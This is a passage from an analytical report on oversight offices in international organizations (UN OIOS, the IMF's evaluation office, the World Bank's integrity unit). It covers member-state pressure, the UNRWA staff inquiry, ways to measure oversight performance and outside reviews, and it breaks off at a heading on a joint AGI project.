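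The judges' decision on the facts should be binding. If they find no misconduct, the case ends. Otherwise, the governing body votes within 45 days on whether to remove the chief executive. Removal should need a majority of all members or, where votes are weighted, a majority of both votes and members, so that a few large shareholders cannot decide it alone. The procedure would take about eleven months from the first complaint to the vote, compared with almost 27 in Khan's case.

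The size of the required majority can easily decide the outcome. Removing an ICC judge requires the votes of two thirds of all member states, or 84 of 125. Under that rule, Khan would have kept his post by two votes. A simple majority of all members is probably high enough when judges have already found the misconduct proved, because every abstention and absence counts against removal.

Governments may object that three judges could force them to keep a leader they no longer trust. The governing body could therefore keep a separate power to dismiss the chief executive for loss of confidence, by a vote of two thirds of all members. It would have to state loss of confidence as the reason and could not describe the dismissal as a finding of misconduct. The rules in force on the day of the first complaint should apply until the case ends. A dismissed chief executive should be able to appeal to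 a tribunal named in the charter, which could award compensation but not reinstatement, since a successor may already have the job.

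## Dealing with pressure from member states

The member states of an international organization have a stake in what its oversight office finds. Their companies win the organization's contracts, their citizens work for it, and some governments want a particular programme to succeed or fail. A government can put pressure on the office by withholding money, blocking or closing one of its units, keeping control of evidence, or attacking a finding after it comes out. Governments have sometimes used such pressure to strengthen oversight.

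### The American demand for an inspector general

Until 1993 the main internal oversight units of the UN Secretariat were part of its Department of Administration and Management. Managers often disregarded them, according to *United Nations* (1997), a study of OIOS by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Boutros Boutros-Ghali created a separate office in August 1993, but Congress wanted something closer to a US inspector general, who audits and investigates a government department from inside and reports to both Congress and the department's head.

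The US Congress used the American contribution to get an independent oversight office at the UN. *Public Law 103-236*, dated 30 April 1994, withheld part of the US payments until the President certified that the UN had an independent office for audits, investigations and inspections. By August the conditions covered 20 per cent of the US money for the regular budget and half of the peacekeeping money, according to Global Policy Forum's *Chronology of the UN Financial Situation*. Congress had set aside $287.3 million for the regular budget, so 20 per cent came to about $57 million, roughly ten times what the UN first planned to spend on OIOS in a year.

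The United States argued that the largest contributor to the UN was entitled to ask how the organization spent its money. In a Senate debate in January 1994, one supporter of an inspector general for the UN said that dollars were tight at home and that the post would help to curb waste (Congressional Record, 1994).

The law affected the details of OIOS. In August, just after the General Assembly had created the office, the General Accounting Office told Senator John Glenn that the President could not certify it unless the UN took steps by 30 September that included appointing a qualified head with the Assembly's approval, issuing procedures for carrying out recommendations, and protecting staff who reported wrongdoing. Boutros-Ghali's bulletin of 7 September supplied the missing procedures, gave the head hiring powers, and gave the office a separate line in the budget. On 26 September Glenn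 (1994), in *Under Secretary General for Internal Oversight Services at the United Nations*, told the Senate that the administration had certified the office, which released the remaining 10 per cent of the US contribution.

The UN might have created such an office even without the law, since it had set up the predecessor eight months earlier. The Assembly also departed from the American model by requiring the Secretary-General to get its approval before removing the head of OIOS, whereas a US president can dismiss an inspector general without Congress's approval.

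Congress required a similar certification for the 1997 financial year because it worried that OIOS lacked resources. The office's regular budget rose from $12 million to a proposed $18.6 million for 1998 and 1999. The timing suggests that this second threat helped, although the UN might have expanded a new office anyway.

The money did not give the United States access to OIOS's files. When the US General Accounting Office (GAO) studied OIOS in 1997, OIOS refused to show it any working papers, or any report that had not already gone to the Secretary-General and the General Assembly. Only 39 of OIOS's 162 reports had gone to them. GAO concluded that the rules allowed OIOS to be independent, but without the other documents it could not test whether OIOS acted independently.

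OIOS had a good reason to refuse its largest contributor's auditors access to its files, because other governments would hardly have trusted it otherwise. But the complaint that few reports reached the Assembly was fair, and the head of OIOS declined to change his criteria for submitting them. Member states did not get a general right to see the reports until 2004.

Some governments tried to limit OIOS's reach by arguing in the Fifth Committee that the Secretary-General could not carry out its recommendations in the UN's separately run funds and programmes unless those bodies' boards told him to. The United States and several others replied that OIOS was part of the Secretariat and that its recommendations needed no such approval. If the first group had prevailed, a board could have blocked the recommendations of an audit of its own programme.

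The American demand did relatively little harm because the United States asked for an office with certain powers and left the office to reach its own findings. Withholding dues to enforce a demand is still dangerous. UN dues are a treaty obligation, and only a very large contributor can put serious pressure on the organization by withholding them. That contributor's next condition may not be as useful to the other members.

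### How the Procurement Task Force ended

Governments can also weaken an oversight office by letting one of its units expire. On 12 January 2006, after the oil-for-food scandal, the head of OIOS set up the Procurement Task Force to investigate fraud in UN purchasing at headquarters and in peacekeeping missions. According to the United Nations, the task force was meant to last six months. The UN later extended it to the end of 2007. The Daily Star (2007) reported that by then it had 18 members, seven of them from Paul Volcker's oil-for-food inquiry.

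In one 18-month period, the Task Force issued 22 reports on 63 cases and identified ten significant corruption schemes, according to the United Nations. As a result, the UN removed 20 companies from its list of suppliers, and it removed 11 more after three further reports. A press article, *UN fraud team wins a year's reprieve*, put the value of the contracts involved at $610 million and the UN's losses at $25 million or more. Over 250 cases remained, which would have taken about six years at the Task Force's earlier rate.

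The Task Force also had opponents. Inquiries of this kind had led to the 2007 conviction of Russia's highest-ranking UN diplomat for money laundering. Singapore resisted renewing the Task Force's mandate, saying investigators had treated one of its citizens at the UN high-handedly. The United States, whose prosecutors had been the most active in pursuing the resulting cases, wanted an extension. In December 2007, last-minute bargaining over the UN's two-year budget gave the Task Force one more year.

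Robert Appleton, who led the unit, said that five people were leaving because of the uncertainty the short extensions created, and that few good investigators wanted a six-month contract. He also expected companies to "delay and wait us out". A supplier that knows when the investigators' contracts end has little reason to hand over its accounts before then.

In October 2008 the Fifth Committee discussed moving the Task Force's work into OIOS's permanent Investigations Division. Singapore's delegate said that Singapore had strongly supported the unit in 2006 as a stopgap (United Nations, 2008). Russia went further, according to a *Washington Post* account of the negotiations quoted by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank that often criticizes the UN. Russia first proposed barring Appleton and his staff from UN jobs for three years, then for six months, and then dropped the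 ban. It next proposed that transferring the unit's skills to the permanent division "shall not involve the transfer of human resources". The United States, European countries and Japan blocked this as well.

The Assembly settled the matter on 24 December 2008 in resolution 63/265, published as the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on its activities* (2009). It reasoned that an "ad hoc body" could not sustain the UN's fight against fraud in the long term. The remaining cases would go to the Investigations Division, and the Secretary-General was to ensure OIOS had enough expertise within its approved structure. The resolution omits Russia's wording about human resources but requires the UN's normal recruitment rules, so the Task Force's investigators could not transfer to OIOS automatically. The Assembly also noted the audit committee's work "with appreciation"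 but only took note of the Task Force's.

#### Retaliation or a planned ending

The argument that this was retaliation rests on who objected and what they asked for. A proposal to bar named investigators from UN employment is unrelated to whether a unit should be temporary. Reuters' *Ex-United Nations official Inga-Britt Ahlenius is critical of Ban Ki-moon's leadership* (2010) also reports that some developing countries, backed by Russia, saw the Task Force as a crusade against poor countries and pressed Ban not to rehire Appleton, whose appointment Ban later blocked. This account comes from unnamed Western diplomats, whose governments had mostly been on the other side.

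The opponents had some reasonable arguments. The UN had always described the Task Force as temporary, and an earlier UN document gave the end of 2007 as its expected finish date. A unit that investigates purchasing in peacekeeping missions will examine many people from poorer countries, so its cases may look biased even if it chooses them fairly. A former US prosecutor ran the unit and US prosecutors took up many of its cases, which probably added to the appearance of bias.

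The complaints about due process (fair treatment of the accused) also deserve serious attention, because an investigator's report can end a career long before a judge looks at the evidence. In resolution 63/265, the General Assembly told OIOS to "fully address and respect" the due process rights of staff, which suggests that the concern extended beyond Singapore. But unfair treatment in one investigation can be addressed by reviewing that investigation, and is a poor reason to disband a unit with more than 250 open cases.

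Both explanations are probably true in part. Because the Task Force would close unless its supporters won each extension, its opponents never had to win a vote to abolish it. The Assembly was right to prefer a permanent unit, but it closed the temporary one before the permanent one was ready. In the resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about vacancies in the Investigations Division since the start of 2008. The vacancies continued, and by July 2010 the UN had also lost some of its top investigators, as Lynch reported. The Assembly could have avoided the gap by keeping the Task Force open until the division had filled a set number of posts.

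### The inquiry into UNRWA staff

In January 2024 Israel gave Philippe Lazzarini, then head of UNRWA, the names of 12 employees it accused of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Lazzarini ended the accused employees' contracts at once, and António Guterres asked OIOS to investigate. Western governments were already starting to suspend funding for UNRWA. Further allegations in March and April brought the number of accused to 19, out of about 13,000 UNRWA staff in Gaza.

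OIOS finished in the summer. The United Nations' *Note to correspondents* (2024) gives the results in three groups:

| Finding | Staff members | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OIOS obtained no evidence of involvement | 1 | Returned to work |
| The evidence was insufficient to support involvement | 9 | OIOS closed the cases |
| The evidence indicated possible involvement | 9 | UNRWA ended their contracts |

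The nine in the last row lost their jobs, but OIOS had not established that they joined the attack. Lazzarini (2024) said the evidence could indicate their involvement "if authenticated and corroborated". He dismissed them "in the interest of the Agency", which did not require him to prove misconduct. OIOS also did not show that the nine in the middle group were innocent.

In UNifeed's *UN / UNRWA Staff Investigation* (2024), the UN's deputy spokesman, Farhan Haq, described how OIOS investigated UNRWA staff. Investigators visited Israel to question officials and examine their information, and went to Amman for UNRWA's records. They also checked email and UNRWA vehicle data and asked other governments what they knew. But Israel kept custody of its evidence, and OIOS could not independently authenticate most of it.

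Governments have good reasons to guard such material, since it can reveal how they listen to an enemy's calls. But an investigator with only a copy of a text message cannot examine the phone it came from, and may be unable to check whether the phone belonged to the suspect, whether the message is complete, or whether anyone changed it. A government that provides only copies can affect the outcome by choosing what to show, without forging anything. It may also lose cases it deserves to win, because the investigators cannot rely on what it shows them.

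The full OIOS report is confidential. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet strongly opposed to UNRWA, obtained a copy, and its article *How the UN Tossed Out Israeli Intel To Downplay UNRWA's Ties* describes some of the cases. In one, an employee's phone had allegedly received a summons to a meeting point before the attack and, hours later, an instruction to bring two anti-tank missiles. The employee denied involvement. OIOS found nothing apart from the Israeli material showing that he had acted on the messages, so it judged the evidence insufficient.

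Messages like these would worry any employer, but they are also consistent with the man belonging to an armed group and staying at home that day. OIOS was investigating participation in the attack and applied the UN's usual "clear and convincing" test. An investigator who only had to decide whether he was more likely than not a member of Hamas might well have upheld the accusation on the same evidence.

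### The American criticism and the UN's reply

The inspector general of USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, had been investigating UNRWA separately. In October 2024, OIOS refused to give that office an unredacted copy of its report, but it supplied one about a year later. Kaplan and Bottary (2025) then set out the inspector general's criticisms in *Identified Deficiencies in the United Nations (UN) Office of Internal Oversight Services*, a memo to the US representative for UN management and reform. The Jerusalem Post's *US inspector general criticizes UN probe of UNRWA staff* covered the memo after its release in September 2026.

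OIOS drew no conclusions about whether the 19 belonged to Hamas's military wing or another armed group. UNRWA explicitly banned such membership on 10 June 2024, and Kaplan and Bottary's best argument is that OIOS could have widened its inquiry then. The investigation had less than two months left, and it would have been unfair to punish someone under the new rule for earlier membership. But it was reasonable to investigate current membership, and OIOS could have opened a second case.

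They also complain that OIOS did not explain how it searched the suspects' email, for example by listing the keywords it used. This is fair, since finding nothing of interest means little to a reader who doesn't know what the investigators searched for.

Kaplan and Bottary's argument about authentication is weaker. They consider it unreasonable to expect anyone to authenticate material captured from Hamas, and they stress that OIOS offered no evidence of forgery. But the party bringing an accusation normally has to show that its evidence is genuine. If nobody outside Israel could test the originals, the lack of evidence of forgery is not very reassuring. Kaplan and Bottary report that their own office found no reason to doubt the material, but describe no tests.

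The allegation of a cover-up comes from an unnamed Western diplomat quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *UN Sought to ‘Cover-Up’ UNRWA Staff’s Role in Oct 7 Attack*, not from the memo. Kaplan and Bottary wrote that their office had referred 17 people for possible exclusion from US-funded work. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, told Guterres that these were 17 of the 19 people OIOS had investigated, which the memo does not state. According to Fox News, an investigation the office concluded in April 2025 connected three UNRWA employees with the attack and found that 14 others were affiliates of Hamas. If these are the same 17 people, the American office tied fewer of them to the attack than OIOS did, and most of the disagreement is about Hamas membership.

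#### Who was judging whom

The US inspector general's office is independent of USAID by law, but it belongs to a government with a strong interest in what the office finds. The State Department wants UNRWA dismantled, and President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in February 2025, a day after the office criticized his administration's treatment of USAID. This is a reason to check Kaplan and Bottary's arguments one by one, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

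The UN was an interested party too, since it was investigating its own agency while donors were suspending their payments. It has said little publicly about the memo. A spokesman said only that Grassley's letter "will be answered", and would not discuss the criticisms. The fullest defence came before the memo, in late 2025, when William Deere, UNRWA's representative in Washington, told Fox News that the UN had given the inspector general an unredacted report months earlier. He also complained that Israel had not supplied the evidence behind its claims or taken action against any of the accused in its own courts. The complaint about evidence supports OIOS's account of its difficulties, but it does not explain why OIOS left membership out.

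The inspector general has since referred many more people, bringing the total to 101 current or former UNRWA staff, according to a summary on the USAID OIG site, *USAID Inspector General’s Continuing Investigation Leads to Referral*. By late August 2026, the State Department had excluded one of them. The delay may be bureaucratic, but almost none of these accusations had led to a decision by then, even within the US government.

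UNRWA's management has meanwhile dismissed people without waiting for findings. Its acting head, Christian Saunders, ended the contracts of 70 employees in Gaza who were among 100 that Israel accused in July 2024. The Algemeiner's *UNRWA Chief Blames Israel for Dismissal of 70 Gaza Staffers* (2026) reports him saying that UNRWA had no proof they belonged to Hamas. He feared that Israeli strikes aimed at them would also kill schoolchildren and other staff. If his account is right, these people lost their jobs because of the accusation alone. Nobody has cleared them, and if some do belong to Hamas, the stated reason for dismissal would not warn their next employer. Kaplan and Bottary raised the same worry about the earlier dismissals.

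American legislators are also using funding as leverage again. The House of Representatives put a clause in a 2027 funding bill that would make US support conditional on cooperation with federal investigations, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *UN Is Actively Obstructing US Probe*. The inspector general has asked six UN agencies for the names and birth dates of staff on US-funded projects, and none has provided them. In 1994 Congress asked for an office that would serve every member, but the new clause would make the agencies answer to one government's investigators, and other contributors could demand the same.

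It would have helped more to agree that two forensic experts, acceptable to both sides, could examine the original phones and recordings in an Israeli laboratory. The experts could have told OIOS whether the items were genuine without taking them away or revealing how Israel got them. Either side might still have refused, but other governments would then have known which one was responsible.

### Shareholders and the Washington offices

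In the 1990s the United States also wanted more oversight at the World Bank and the IMF. A bill in the US Congress directed the Treasury to have American representatives press each international financial institution to set up an independent office with the powers of an inspector general. The institution's executive board would appoint the head of the office and receive the office's reports. This provision relied on the US voice and vote, without the threat to withhold dues that Congress used against the UN. Neither INT nor the IEO matches the office proposed in the bill, since INT answers to the Bank's President and the IEO cannot investigate anyone.

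Less is on record about large shareholders trying to weaken INT or the IEO. The clearest instance at the IEO came when several Executive Directors objected to its evaluation of the euro area loans. INT's known disputes have mostly been with the Bank's own staff and management. The sparse record could mean that the two offices are well protected, that governments see little to fear from them, or that the pressure happens in private.

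Good protection is the least convincing explanation for the IEO's resistance to pressure from member states, because their representatives on the Executive Board control its budget and can dismiss its director. The office went ahead with its euro area report despite the objections, but it left out two of the loans, so the objectors got part of what they wanted.

The IEO's limited mandate better explains why governments leave it alone. The office accuses nobody and usually studies finished loans. If that is the reason, governments should object when an evaluation comes close to a loan that is still running, and some of their representatives did object over Greece. The explanation works much less well for INT, whose cases can lead to a ban on a company. A government might want to protect a large national company, just as Singapore wanted to protect its citizen at the UN. But it would have to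 influence the Sanctions Board as well as INT, which may deter some governments.

Member states could also press the Bank privately. At the UN, Russia had to put its amendments to a committee of all member states, and the details soon reached a newspaper. At the Bank, a finance minister who dislikes an INT investigation can telephone the President. In the India health case, several contacts at the Bank told the government about INT's findings, and it could have objected informally to any of these contacts. Any resulting concession would probably appear in the Bank's plan for responding to a report, which is not published.

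The weakness of this explanation is that outsiders would also see silence if nobody had applied any pressure. The IEO's modest mandate probably explains most of the silence there. At INT, outsiders cannot tell independence from discreet interference. The Bank could make the two easier to distinguish by having INT's head log every approach from a government about a case, including any made through the President's office. Outside experts should read the log, because the Audit Committee's directors represent some of the same governments, and the Bank could publish the number of approaches each year.

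## Judging whether the office works

An oversight office can be independent and still change very little. In 2017, 76 per cent of the IMF staff who answered a survey gave the IEO's independence one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. A year later, an outside panel agreed that the IEO was independent but concluded that it had too little impact (Kaberuka, Chia and Meyersson, *Time for a reboot at a critical time for multilateralism*, 2018). The IEO replied that it had no doubt its impact fell well short of its potential.

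An office can also do some of its work well without being independent. One controlled by the chief executive might be very good at catching false expense claims but never examine the chief executive's own decisions. So independence and effectiveness need separate tests.

To test the office's independence, an outsider can list the organization's largest decisions and losses of the past five years before reading any of the office's reports, and then count how many of those decisions and losses the office examined. An outsider can also compare one of the office's reports with a report on the same subject by a department that answers to management. For example, the IEO and the IMF's policy department both evaluated the Fund's lending to Argentina. *Report of the External Evaluation of the Independent Evaluation Office* (Lissakers, Husain and Woods, 2006) pointed out that the IEO criticized specific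 actions by the Board and management, while the policy department wrote only about "the Fund".

To test effectiveness, an outsider can pick ten important recommendations, each three to five years old, and find out what happened to the problem behind each one. The selection should be random, because an office asked for examples will offer its successes. OIOS did a similar check in 2025 on the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, three years after evaluating it. The commission had carried out all three recommendations, and more Caribbean countries were taking part in its events. This is the right kind of evidence, but OIOS was judging the results of its own advice, and participation may have risen for other reasons.

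### One year of OIOS figures

Most readers will start with an office's annual report, which mainly describes its activity. Between July 2024 and June 2025, OIOS issued 305 reports outside peace operations: 150 investigation reports, 65 notices closing a case, 57 audits, 8 evaluations and 25 advisory reports. The total shows that OIOS was busy, but a notice closing a case adds as much to it as an audit that took months.

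The reports contained 576 recommendations, but their severity is more informative than their number, which any auditor can raise by splitting one recommendation into three. OIOS rated seven of them critical, meaning that management had to act at once, and all seven concerned the UN refugee agency. None of the 352 recommendations to the Secretariat was critical. The Secretariat may have had no critical problems that year, but OIOS also found that more than 70 old recommendations on the governance of the Secretariat's information technology were still outstanding and still affecting its controls. OIOS should at some point give a higher rating to a problem that managers have left alone for years.

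Managers accepted nearly all the recommendations, which may mean that they were good or that they required little change. Kaberuka and colleagues warned against judging the IEO by how often the Board agrees with it, because an office that wants a high score will avoid unpopular subjects. They suggested also asking whether the office had brought new thinking to the Board and management, although this can't be quantified.

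OIOS received 1,036 reports of misconduct outside peace operations and assigned 241 of them, or 23 per cent, for investigation. It referred or redirected 508 to other bodies, filed 250 for information and was still reviewing 37. These figures show that people are willing to complain to OIOS and that it does not investigate most of the reports it receives, but not whether it picked the right cases. To judge that, someone outside the office would have to read a sample of the 250 reports it filed and find out what the other bodies did with the 508.

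In 2025, OIOS assigned a larger share in peace operations, 37 per cent, possibly because the cases there are more serious. According to OIOS, 38 per cent of the investigations it closed that year concerned sexual exploitation and abuse. New investigations of such abuse fell by 48 per cent from 2024, to 65. There could have been less abuse, but the fall could also have come from smaller missions or from victims no longer knowing where to complain.

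OIOS took 11.4 months on average to finish an investigation, almost four months less than the year before. A shorter average is usually good, but an office can also shorten its average by neglecting its hardest cases. Suppose it closes 80 simple cases after 6 months each and 20 hard ones after 30 months each. The average is 10.8 months. If it leaves half of the hard cases unfinished, the average drops to 8.7 months, although no case was finished faster.

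The average age of open cases at OIOS stayed at 7.5 months. This is mildly reassuring, because neglected cases would normally raise the average. It isn't conclusive, because a large influx of new complaints lowers the average, and OIOS has had one. The age of the oldest tenth of open cases would be a better check.

INT's work has a more tangible result, the debarment of firms. The Bank issued 45 debarments in its 2010 financial year, but a lower total in another year could mean less fraud, fewer investigators or more settlements. The total is useful only alongside the number of complaints INT received, cases it dropped and cases it lost before the Sanctions Board. Even these figures do not include bribes that no one reported.

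### Why savings set against cost mislead

OIOS's auditors identified $4.2 million in potential recoveries that year, less than six cents for every dollar of the office's budget.

The $4.2 million is a poor measure of OIOS's worth, partly because a few audits account for much of it. Overpayments to the refugee agency's partners in Egypt make up $1.8 million. About $1.36 million relates to peace operations, which the report otherwise leaves out. OIOS did not count up to $857,000 that the UN could gain by paying certain suppliers promptly, which would have raised the total by as much as a fifth.

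OIOS counts only amounts it can quantify accurately. Its totals therefore exclude results that have no dollar value, such as the release of a child from an armed group or the dismissal of a staff member who exploited a child. If a governing body judged its auditors by savings, they would soon check travel allowances and neglect cybersecurity.

The measure also falls when an organization prevents losses. Suppose an organization pays $200 million in allowances a year and overpays by 3 per cent, or $6 million. Its auditors find half of that and report $3 million in savings. Managers then fix the controls, and overpayments fall to 1 per cent, or $2 million. The auditors again find half and report $1 million. Their reported savings have dropped by two thirds, even though the organization now overpays $4 million less a year.

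A low cost doesn't show that an office works either. Lissakers and colleagues calculated that the IEO took about 0.5 per cent of the Fund's administrative budget in its early years, compared with 1.5 per cent for the World Bank's evaluators and 3 per cent for the Asian Development Bank's. But the panel found little sign that senior management and the Board systematically followed up the IEO's recommendations.

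### Four outside reviews of the IEO

The IMF's Board has outsiders review the IEO about every five years. Besides the panels of 2006 and 2018, Ocampo, Pickford and Rustomjee (2013) reviewed it in *External Evaluation of the Independent Evaluation Office*, and García-Silva, Sembene and Jin (2024) did so in *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*.

| Review | Main evidence | View of the IEO's independence | Main criticism |
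|---|---|---|---|
| Lissakers and colleagues, 2006 | More than 170 interviews, visits to 10 countries, a survey of 760 staff and managers | Essential, and in need of strengthening | Little systematic follow-up; limits on access to records |
| Ocampo and colleagues, 2013 | Interviews with four current or former Managing Directors; meetings in Washington, London and Buenos Aires; a staff survey | Widely seen as the most independent office of its kind | Recommendations grew weaker at each stage of follow-up |
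| Kaberuka and colleagues, 2018 | Interviews in Washington, London and Tokyo; a survey of governments and directors; the IEO's own staff survey | Firmly established | Too little impact |
| García-Silva and colleagues, 2024 | Interviews with every Board office; surveys of staff, governments and outside contacts | Well established | Loose choice of topics; long, slow reports; weak follow-up |

All four panels praised the IEO's work but criticized how it was followed up. Ocampo and colleagues describe a recommendation that was only partly carried out. The IEO had asked the Fund to link each loan's conditions to the reforms and goals they were meant to achieve. The Board endorsed this, along with an interim step of improving a database on loan programmes. The Fund improved the database and considered the matter closed, and nobody checked whether the conditions were now linked to the goals.

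By 2018 the Fund was tracking 96 actions that management had promised in response to IEO reports, and 42 were still open. Kaberuka and colleagues blamed the Board as well as management. Well over 80 per cent of Executive Directors and their alternates usually attended meetings on important policies and countries, but attendance exceeded 80 per cent for only two of the eight IEO reports in the period they reviewed, and for one it was 58 per cent. Low attendance may suggest to managers that the Board does not treat the reports as a priority.

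Deciding what should count as an effect is harder. In 2006, officials in the policy department told the reviewers that when the IEO took up a subject, they liked to study it first so that they could correct problems before anyone told them to. Lissakers and colleagues thought this was potentially wasteful and seemed designed to marginalize the IEO. They were probably right about the motive. But if the department did correct problems, the IEO had improved the Fund before it wrote anything, and a count of completed recommendations would not include that improvement.

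#### How far to trust the reviews

The panels relied heavily on staff surveys, which fewer and fewer people answered. In 2023 about 60 per cent of respondents called the IEO independent or very independent, down about 20 percentage points from 2017. García-Silva and colleagues write that staff's broadly positive perceptions had not markedly changed, and report the fall in a footnote to that sentence.

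Neither the footnote nor the sentence deserves much confidence, because few staff answered the surveys. The response rate was 26 per cent in 2017 and around 10 to 15 per cent in the later surveys. If 12 per cent replied, then of every 100 staff members, about 7 called the IEO independent, 5 were less positive and 88 did not reply. In 2017 the corresponding numbers were 20, 6 and 74. Staff may have lost some faith in the IEO, or a different group of people may have answered.

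Between 2006 and 2012, the share of IMF staff who said they were not at all familiar with the IEO rose from 9 to 21 per cent. This finding is more robust because it doesn't depend on staff's opinion of the office. Staff who are unfamiliar with the IEO are unlikely to be learning from its evaluations.

A favourable review can also miss a weakness that has not yet shown up. In 2013 Ocampo and colleagues found no evidence that the IEO had trouble getting information. Three years later, the IEO reported that it had waited more than a year for documents on Greece. The panel may have been right at the time, since the trouble may have started only when the IEO asked for embarrassing documents. A reviewer should therefore look at what happened when the office requested the most embarrassing documents, and should report if it never requested any.

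The reviewers also had ties to the Fund. The Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (2018) noted that all three members of the 2018 panel were former IMF executive directors, alternates or governors. According to the IMF's *The Terms of Reference for the Panel* (2023), all three members of the next panel had been executive directors, and one had also worked at the IEO. One of them, Zhongxia Jin, sat on the Board until May 2022 and had chaired its Evaluation Committee, so he had helped to oversee the IEO during part of the period under review, 2019 to 2023. He left the panel for a new job in April 2024, after most of the work was done.

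Former directors understand the Board, and these panels were fairly tough on it. But former directors are less likely than outsiders to ask whether the Board should supervise the IEO. Adding one member with no history at the Fund, perhaps a national auditor, would be an easy improvement.

The Board has acted on some of the panels' advice. It set up formal tracking of recommendations after the first review, and the Fund's internal auditors took over the tracking from the policy department after the second. When the Board discussed the fourth review, most directors supported evaluating some new policies at an early stage, according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024). The IEO has since adopted an evaluation policy that incorporates the panel's recommendations. Yet each of the next three panels repeated some version of the 2006 warning by Lissakers and colleagues that the IEO could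 become "bureaucratized, routinized and marginalized", so outside reviews need following up as much as the IEO's own reports do.

### Reviews of OIOS

OIOS has no equivalent of the IMF's panels. It commissioned a separate quality assessment of each of its three functions, and in August 2025 it reported how far it had got with the results:

| Function | When the assessment finished | Recommendations | Still open |
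|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 2022 | 22 | 4 |
| Internal audit | 2024 | 9 | 6 |
| Inspection and evaluation | Between July 2024 and June 2025 | 7 | 5 |

Fifteen of the 38 recommendations were open. The evaluation function looks worst, but its assessors had only just finished their review. The four old recommendations on investigations are more worrying, because OIOS has had about three years to deal with them. OIOS publishes how long other departments take to carry out its recommendations, and governments can fairly hold it to the same standard.

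A fourth review is supposed to cover the governance of OIOS as a whole, including how it protects its independence, manages vacancies and coordinates its divisions. These questions matter most to an outsider. OIOS's *Terms of Reference* (2024) set a deadline of 30 June 2025 for the review, but in August 2025 OIOS expected to finish it by the end of June 2026.

The terms give the head of OIOS much control over this review. The head selects the reviewers, comments on their draft and receives the final report, which then goes to the Secretary-General and the Independent Audit Advisory Committee. The public may get a summary. The reviewers write their own conclusions and cannot have worked at OIOS in the past three years, so the review can still find fault with the office. But OIOS would criticize any other department that picked its own inspectors. The Committee could choose the reviewers instead,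 and the UN could publish the report with confidential details removed, much as the IMF publishes its panels' reports.

### Comparisons across organizations

An office's own history cannot show whether its peers do better, but the Joint Inspection Unit, whose inspectors work across the UN system, compares offices that do the same job in different agencies. In its *Review of the state of the investigation function* (2020), the Unit found that some organizations still divided investigations among several offices. It also called for formal procedures for handling allegations against executive heads, and against the heads and staff of oversight offices. Such comparisons are better at finding missing rules than at showing whether agencies with those rules catch more wrongdoers.

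Academic research has a similar limit. Grigorescu (2010), in *The Spread of Bureaucratic Oversight Mechanisms across Intergovernmental Organizations*, compared dozens of organizations to explain why they adopted oversight offices, not whether the offices work. Weaver (2010), in *The Politics of Performance Evaluation*, studied the IEO closely and described how its aims conflict, since outsiders want it to criticize the IMF but staff learn more readily from evaluators they see as colleagues.

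*The performance of international organizations* (2023), by Eckhard, Jankauskas and colleagues, tries to measure results by using machine learning to classify sentences in evaluation reports as positive, negative or neutral. It scores 1,082 activities of nine UN organizations by their share of positive sentences. The scores agreed well with ratings that human evaluators had given at the World Bank. The method can compare far more reports than people could read. But the score measures how favourable a report is, which may reflect the quality of the project or the evaluator's wish to win another contract.

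### Complaints against the head of OIOS

Two heads of OIOS have faced serious complaints, and both times the UN struggled to find someone suitable to judge the complaints. In 2004 the UN staff union accused Dileep Nair of favouritism in recruitment and promotion, among other things. Nair denied wrongdoing. In November Kofi Annan decided there was no case for further action, and the union responded by voting no confidence in senior management.

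Annan may well have been right on the evidence. But Nair's job was to oversee Annan's own Secretariat, so clearing him looked like a favour, and charging him would have looked like revenge. The following March, Paul Volcker's oil-for-food panel criticized Nair for using the programme's funds to pay an assistant whose work had little to do with the programme. The panel's criticism had some authority because the panel was independent of both men.

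The second case began in 2014, when Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave the French authorities a confidential report. It contained allegations that French soldiers in the Central African Republic had sexually abused children. In 2015 OIOS, under Carman Lapointe, investigated Kompass for the leak. Ban Ki-moon then appointed an independent panel led by Marie Deschamps, a former Canadian Supreme Court judge, to examine how the UN had handled the allegations.

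The Deschamps panel concluded in December 2015 that Lapointe had abused her authority. It criticized her for opening the case against Kompass outside OIOS's usual process for assessing complaints. OIOS cleared Kompass in January 2016. Lapointe's term had ended in September 2015, so the panel's finding came too late to affect how she ran the office.

The rules that protect a head of OIOS who resists pressure from senior officials also protect one who misuses the office's powers. OIOS cannot solve this problem by investigating itself. Its table for 2024–25 lists two investigations under its own name, but outsiders have little reason to trust the results, even if the work was impeccable. Complaints against the head should go to another organization's investigators, as should complaints against a chief executive.

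### Warning signs

An outsider with a few days and no access to confidential files can check an oversight office for signs of trouble. Each sign below could have an innocent explanation, so the third column gives a question that would help show whether there is a real problem.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Several years without a critical finding about headquarters | Headquarters is well run | Which of the organization's five largest risks has the office examined? |
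| A sharp fall in complaints | Less misconduct | Do anonymous staff surveys also find less of it? |
| Faster investigations | Better methods | How old are the oldest tenth of open cases? |
| Management often studies a subject just before the office does | Managers want to fix problems early | What did they change, and does their report name anyone responsible? |
| Managers accept nearly every recommendation | The advice is sound | When did the office last insist on something that management opposed? |
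| An outside review runs late, or only a summary comes out | Staff shortages or confidential cases | Who chose the reviewers, and who has read the full text? |
| Successive reviews make the same criticism | The problem is hard | What did the governing body do after the last one? |

The treatment of people who complain is worth checking separately, because witnesses will eventually stop coming forward to an office that cannot protect them. In the year to June 2025, the UN's Ethics Office sent OIOS ten new cases of possible retaliation, and OIOS completed two such investigations. One concerned a witness who reported threats several years after taking part in an OIOS investigation. Ten cases is a small number for an organization of the UN's size, which could mean that retaliation is rare or that most victims have decided reporting it is pointless.

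## Designing an oversight office for a joint AGI project

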